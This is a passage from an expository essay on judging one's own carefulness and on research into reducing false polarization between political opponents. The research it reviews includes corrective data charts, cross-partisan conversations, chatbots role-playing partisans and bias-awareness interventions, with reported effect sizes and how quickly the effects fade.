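Something is good evidence of care if careful people have it much more often than careless people do. A record of predictions can be such evidence. Suppose careful people get 70% of their yes-or-no predictions right, careless people get 55% right, and Helen gets 15 out of 20 right. Her result is (0.7/0.55)¹⁵ × (0.3/0.45)⁵, or about 4.9, times as likely if she is careful as if she is careless. If there was a 50% chance that she was careful before we saw her record, there is now about an 83% chance, compared with 53% if the evidence were her feeling of being careful.

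Her record of predictions is useful only if she wrote them down in advance and counts all of them. It should also include questions on which she and Marcus made different predictions, such as how many of the 100 students would graduate. A good record on elections wouldn't show much about her judgment of university admissions.

Having changed one's mind can also be evidence of being careful. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of careful people and 15% of careless people have given up a view they liked because of the evidence. If someone had a 50% chance of being careful, learning that they had done this would raise it to about 73%. The reason for the change matters, because someone who changed sides when all their friends did has given very little evidence of being careful. Someone who was right from the start may also have had no reason to change.

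A view is more worrying when it stays the same while the reasons for it change. Kelly describes people who pick up an opinion early in life, perhaps from their parents, and later admit that their first reasons were poor but say they now have better ones. The new reasons may well be better, but holding the opinion for years has also influenced which objections they looked for and which explanations they thought of. Kelly admits that he can't remember a time when he knew about the moral dispute over abortion but had no opinion on it. He suggests that people should be less confident in beliefs with this kind of history, unless they have a special reason to think they treat unwelcome evidence differently from most people.

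Predictions can't settle whether it is fair to reserve places by race, and a person may have had no occasion to change her mind about it. Ballantyne points out that deans and journal editors who might be biased step aside and let someone else decide. Helen and Marcus could each write an unsigned page about the offer and give both pages to someone with no stake in the plan. The reader might still prefer one writer's style or values, but would at least be comparing the same amount of reasoning from each, without knowing how careful either had felt while writing.

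## What helps people see the complexity of an opponent's view?

Researchers have shown people their opponents' real answers, had them talk with opponents or with chatbots playing opponents, and taught them about bias. Many of these methods improve people's picture of the other side or their feelings toward it, at least for a while. None of the studies directly asked people whether their own view was the more nuanced one, and none found that people became less convinced that it was.

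Helen could learn more about what Marcus thinks, like him more, or become less sure of her own objectivity, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, people who could state their opponents' reasons well thought only slightly better of them, and Helen might grow fond of Marcus over lunch without learning anything about his view of the graduate's offer. The asymmetry could shrink because Helen thinks better of Marcus's reasoning or because she thinks less of her own. Most of the research has tried to change what people think of their opponents.

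### Showing people the real answers

In their last affirmative action experiment, Sherman and colleagues told 58 students at Stanford and Princeton that they would negotiate over the graduate's offer with somebody who disagreed with them. Each student opened two envelopes containing handwritten answers, supposedly from two possible opponents. The researchers had made up both sets. One opponent had the general ideology and the views on abortion and immigration that real opponents had reported in an earlier experiment. The other had the views that students had wrongly expected. The students then rated their prospects on nine-point scales:

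| What students rated | Opponent with real views | Opponent with expected views |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Likely success of the negotiation | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Positive feelings about negotiating | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Students saw the two opponents side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast. When the researchers looked only at the first envelope each student opened, the difference in feelings remained (6.3 compared with 5.3). The difference in expected success fell just short of statistical significance, and the two opponents scored about the same on common ground.

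These ratings are closer to a measure of how much the students liked an opponent than of what they knew about opponents. Nobody told the students which opponent was typical, so they had no reason to change their minds about opponents in general. The negotiation also never took place. The realistic opponent's views were milder, and students may look forward more to meeting anyone who disagrees with them less.

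*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) did measure what people learned. The researchers asked 483 Democrats and Republicans to estimate, from 0 to 100, how much a typical member of the other party supported political violence and undemocratic practices. Democrats guessed too high by 41 points for violence and 46 for undemocratic practices, and Republicans by 25 and 32. Some participants then saw a chart of the other party's average answer in a 2022 survey. Others saw the average with either a bar covering the middle 75% of answers or a dot for each respondent. A control group saw only their own guesses.

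Later, the people who had seen the survey data tried to recall the averages for five of the ten questions. Their answers were lower than their first guesses by 13 points for violence and 38 points for undemocratic practices. They were now nearly right about undemocratic practices but still 17 points too high about violence. They did worse when asked what share of opponents had answered above 50, overestimating it by 22 points for violence and 28 for undemocratic practices. So they had learned roughly what the average was but still greatly overestimated the number of extremists, even if they had seen a dot for each person.

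The dots also seemed to have the largest effect on people's own attitudes. People who saw them expressed about 4 points less support for violence and 6 points less for undemocratic practices than the control group. The average alone lowered both by about 3 points, and the bar lowered them by less. Markant and colleagues had expected that showing the spread of opinion would weaken the effect. But a simpler analysis showed no overall difference among the four groups, so it is too early to say which chart works best.

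People whose guesses had been furthest off, and who therefore had the most to learn, trusted the data least. That could be motivated reasoning or ordinary suspicion of a surprising result, like doubting a bathroom scale that shows an unexpected weight.

People who accept a correction may still feel the same about their opponents. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024) describes research by Sean Westwood and colleagues, who surveyed the same people repeatedly. Participants' guesses about how much the other party supported violence and undemocratic practices varied greatly between surveys, much more than their other answers did. If people make a new guess each time they're asked, the guess probably isn't what makes them hostile, and correcting it would change little else.

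### Hearing an opponent grant a point

A chart can show Helen where the plan's opponents stand, but not what troubles them about their own position. Sherman and colleagues describe research by Puccio and Ross that comes closer to showing this. People with opposing views on affirmative action either explained their own position or described the arguments from the other side that they found most convincing. Hearing opponents explain their own position did not reduce false polarization, but hearing them grant some of the other side's arguments reduced it significantly.

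The difference makes sense because Helen already expects Marcus to say that setting places aside by race is unfair, so she learns nothing new when he does. If he says that he keeps thinking about the 100 students who might never come, she learns that he has a doubt. He can tell her this without changing his position, but he needs a reason to mention something he would normally leave out. Of these methods, this one seems best suited to showing people their opponents' ambivalence, though it needs a larger and more recent test.

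Spohn and colleagues tested whether people think better of an opponent with complex views. In their fourth study, 598 people read a statement by an invented member of the other party, whose policy views were either highly complex or not complex. They then rated that person's morality, objectivity, likeability, trustworthiness and intelligence. Readers gave higher ratings to the opponent with complex views (*d* = 0.34). If ratings follow a bell curve, about 63% of the people who read about that opponent gave a higher rating than the average for the opponent whose views were not complex.

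The researchers estimate that 40.9% of this effect came from readers seeing the person's views as more complex, apart from any effect of seeing them as less extreme. That figure is less certain than the effect itself because the researchers randomly assigned which statement people read, but not how complex they thought it was. Some readers may have called the views complex because they already liked the person.

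This result seems to conflict with the finding by Siev's group that people don't like an opponent any better for accepting points on both sides. But Siev's group varied only a person's doubts about a single issue, while Spohn's group used complexity to mean variety across policies. An opponent whose views vary in this way will probably agree with the reader on some policies. If so, readers may have been responding to agreement as well as nuance. Marcus might then gain more of Helen's goodwill by sharing her view of immigration than by admitting his doubts about the plan.

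### Conversations with people and with chatbots

Conversation lets people ask what an opponent means, but its effect depends on the topic. In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman had strangers from opposing American parties talk about their idea of a perfect day. Hostility toward the other party fell sharply after these conversations, but not after conversations about political disagreements.

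Political discussion worked better in Britain. According to *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, people who had talked with a supporter of another party were 1.2 points more sympathetic to that party's supporters, on an 11-point scale, than people still waiting for their turn (*d* = 0.43). They were also more willing to discuss politics with opponents (*d* = 0.47). But talking helped less when partners disagreed. People may therefore learn least about why they disagree in the conversations that most increase their sympathy for opponents.

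Many people would rather avoid such conversations. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 608 American partisans choose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and a period of reflecting on their own death. Participants had to do whatever they chose last. On average, they found the conversation about as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, and 5.1 minutes if it was a chatbot.

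The researchers then tested whether people could learn from a chatbot standing in for the other party. They had 500 partisans guess a typical opponent's attitudes to environmentally friendly products on a scale from 1 to 5, talk with the chatbot for ten minutes, and guess again. The chatbot's instructions were to answer as a typical Republican or Democrat, but didn't specify any positions. When the researchers put the same questions to the chatbots, both turned out to hold more extreme views than the people they represented:

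| Party | Average of real members | Chatbot's position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.7 | 3.1 | *d* = 0.61 |
| Democrats | 4.1 | 4.6 | *d* = 0.56 |

People's guesses nevertheless became more accurate, by 0.39 points on average (*d* = 0.46). Democrats started out much further off about Republicans than Republicans did about Democrats, and they improved more (*d* = 0.71 compared with 0.22). A distorted estimate can still reduce someone's error if their own guess was worse. For example, if a Democrat guesses 2.5 for the average Republican and then adopts the chatbot's 3.1, her error falls from 1.2 points to 0.6.

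But a chatbot like this can also mislead people. The same Democrat would still think Republicans cared less about the environment than they do, and more conversations with the chatbot wouldn't correct that. Someone who had guessed 3.7 would become less accurate by trusting it. The study also had no control group, so some people may have improved just by answering the questions a second time.

There is stronger evidence that the chatbots affected how much people liked their opponents. In an experiment with 679 Democrats, those who had talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or had played a video game, rated them at 17. In another experiment, 1,069 partisans chose between talking with a real opponent for three minutes and spending the time thinking about death. Of those who had first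 talked with a chatbot from the other party, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had debated cats and dogs.

Chatbots also let researchers separate a person's party from their opinion, which is hard to do with real partisans. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans wrote down their position on an issue they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant.

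The comparison group talked with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them. People whose chatbot came from the other party and agreed with them felt 4.3 points warmer toward that party than the comparison group did, and placed its members 11 points closer to themselves on a 100-point scale of opinion. People whose chatbot came from their own party but disagreed with them felt 2.3 points colder toward their own party than the comparison group did, and placed its members 5 points further away. Neither conversation noticeably changed people's own positions.

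Participants who placed opponents closer didn't necessarily know them better, because the chatbot's opinion depended on chance and on what the participant had written, not on what members of the party think. So the experiment shows how easily one example can change someone's picture of a whole party. A chatbot that played an unusually fierce opponent might change it just as easily in the other direction. Similarly, people seem to imagine a talkative ideologue when nobody describes an opponent to them.

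Participants also enjoyed the surprising conversations less. On a five-point scale, they were 0.3 points less satisfied with an opponent who agreed with them, and 0.8 points less satisfied with an ally who disagreed, than with an ally who agreed. People may seldom choose such conversations for themselves.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

Most of these studies measured people's feelings immediately after the experiment. When researchers have checked again later, little of the improvement has remained:

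| Study | What people did | Immediate effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Democrats talked for five minutes with a Republican chatbot | 9.8 points warmer | 1.0 point warmer after a week, which could be chance |
| Kim and colleagues | Talked with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them | 4.3 points warmer | No detectable difference after a month or more |
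| Santoro and Broockman | Talked with an opponent about a perfect day | Large fall in hostility | Gone within three months |

For comparison, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 methods, chosen from 252 proposals, on 32,059 Americans. Twenty-three of them reduced hostility toward the other party. The average reduction was 5.0 points on a 100-point scale, and the largest was 10.5. The most effective method was a video of pairs of British people who got along well despite disagreeing about politics. A chatbot that makes people four or five points warmer therefore does about as well as many simpler methods.

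Voelkel and colleagues point out that a five-point reduction equals about eight years of the rise in hostility among Americans. Such comparisons make the effects sound larger than they are, because hostility rose by only about 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016, and the comparison would be the same even if the reduction disappeared by the following week.

The methods that most reduced hostility were generally not the ones that most improved democratic attitudes. Methods that featured likable individuals or shared identities reduced hostility the most, while correcting mistaken beliefs about opponents was among the best ways to reduce support for undemocratic practices. The researchers measured eight outcomes, but not how complex people thought their opponents' views were.

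Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, found that 77 treatments produced an average improvement of 5.4 points, which faded within two weeks. Combining or repeating treatments did little to make the effects larger or longer-lasting. These results weaken the hope that people could keep their goodwill by talking to a chatbot regularly. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, the researchers still consider real dialogue the most effective method, though it is hard to provide to large numbers of people.

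Knowledge might outlast warmth. Helen could lose the friendly feeling she had after talking to Marcus and still remember that he had worried about the 100 students. The only effect Kim and colleagues could still detect at least a month later was a change in belief rather than warmth. People whose chatbot ally had disagreed with them still placed their own party's members about 4 points further away. But their ideas about opponents had gone back to normal, so this is weak evidence that knowledge lasts longer. The follow-up in the week-long chatbot study measured warmth, not whether people remembered what they had learned.

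### Doubting one's own objectivity

A few experiments have tried to change how people see their own thinking. In *Overcoming the Barrier of Narrative Adherence in Conflicts*, Nasie, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2014) asked some Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel to read a description of the bias called naive realism, which didn't mention the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Others read a neutral text. In both the Jewish and the Palestinian samples, people with hawkish views who had read about the bias said they were more open to the other side's account of the conflict than those who had read the neutral text.

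The description did not have this effect on people with dovish views. They may have had less room to change, since doves in the third experiment, whose participants were Jewish, were already less resistant to the other side's account. Hawks in that experiment were also better than doves at identifying the bias in themselves after reading about it. Halperin, Nasie and Pliskin suggest in *Can awareness of psychological biases foster intergroup understanding in intractable conflicts?* that this is why only the hawks became more open.

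This experiment comes closer than the others on political opponents to making people doubt their own objectivity. But Helen could admit to some naive realism and still think Marcus had more of it, and research on the bias blind spot suggests she would. People who have just read about a bias may also guess that the researchers want them to admit to it.

One weakness of telling people to be fair is that they usually think they already are. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) instead asked people evaluating research on capital punishment to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair as possible. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had similar results. The two experiments together had 150 participants.

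Helen could use this method on the two reports about similar plans. When she reads that most of the students did well, she would ask what she would have said if the same report had found that most dropped out. She might then wonder how many universities it covered. This would make her judgment fairer, but it could also strengthen her belief that she is the careful one. The researchers measured how people judged evidence, not how they compared their own reasoning with an opponent's.

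#### Explaining how a policy works

Another approach is to let people discover how little they know. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. They then asked them to explain, step by step, how two of the policies worked. Afterwards, the participants' ratings fell from 3.8 to 3.5.

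Their positions also seemed to become more moderate. The researchers measured extremity as distance from the middle of a seven-point scale, from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme). Among people who gave their position both before and after explaining a policy, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their position didn't become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues argue that people can always find a reason by appealing to a value or a feeling, but that explaining how a policy works exposes the gaps in what they know.

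The change in positions has not replicated. FORRT's page on replications of the study, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists two attempts, both of which failed. In the first, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) found that people again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. The second, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that positions were more extreme when people explained their understanding of a policy.

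So explaining a policy may make people humbler about what they know without making their views more moderate. This humility could still affect the asymmetry, since people can hold extreme views and still have doubts, but it isn't enough to remove it. If Helen finds that she can't explain how the university would choose the 100 students, she may conclude that the question is even harder than she thought, and that Marcus must be naive to be so sure of his answer.

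#### What nobody has measured

No study here shows people becoming less convinced that their view is more nuanced than their opponents'. The closest is Pronin and Kugler's experiment, in which students who had read about the limits of introspection no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates. But the students weren't comparing themselves with opponents, and a person can think she is as biased as everyone else and still think her view is more nuanced.

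Researchers could use the complexity ratings from Spohn's group to test directly whether hearing opponents' doubts helps. People would fill in the ratings, listen to several opponents describe the arguments those opponents find most troubling, and fill them in again that day and a month later. If the gap between their ratings of themselves and of opponents closed, the researchers could check whether ratings of opponents had risen, which would mean people had learned something about the other side, or whether self-ratings had fallen, which would mean they had begun to doubt that they were the careful ones.
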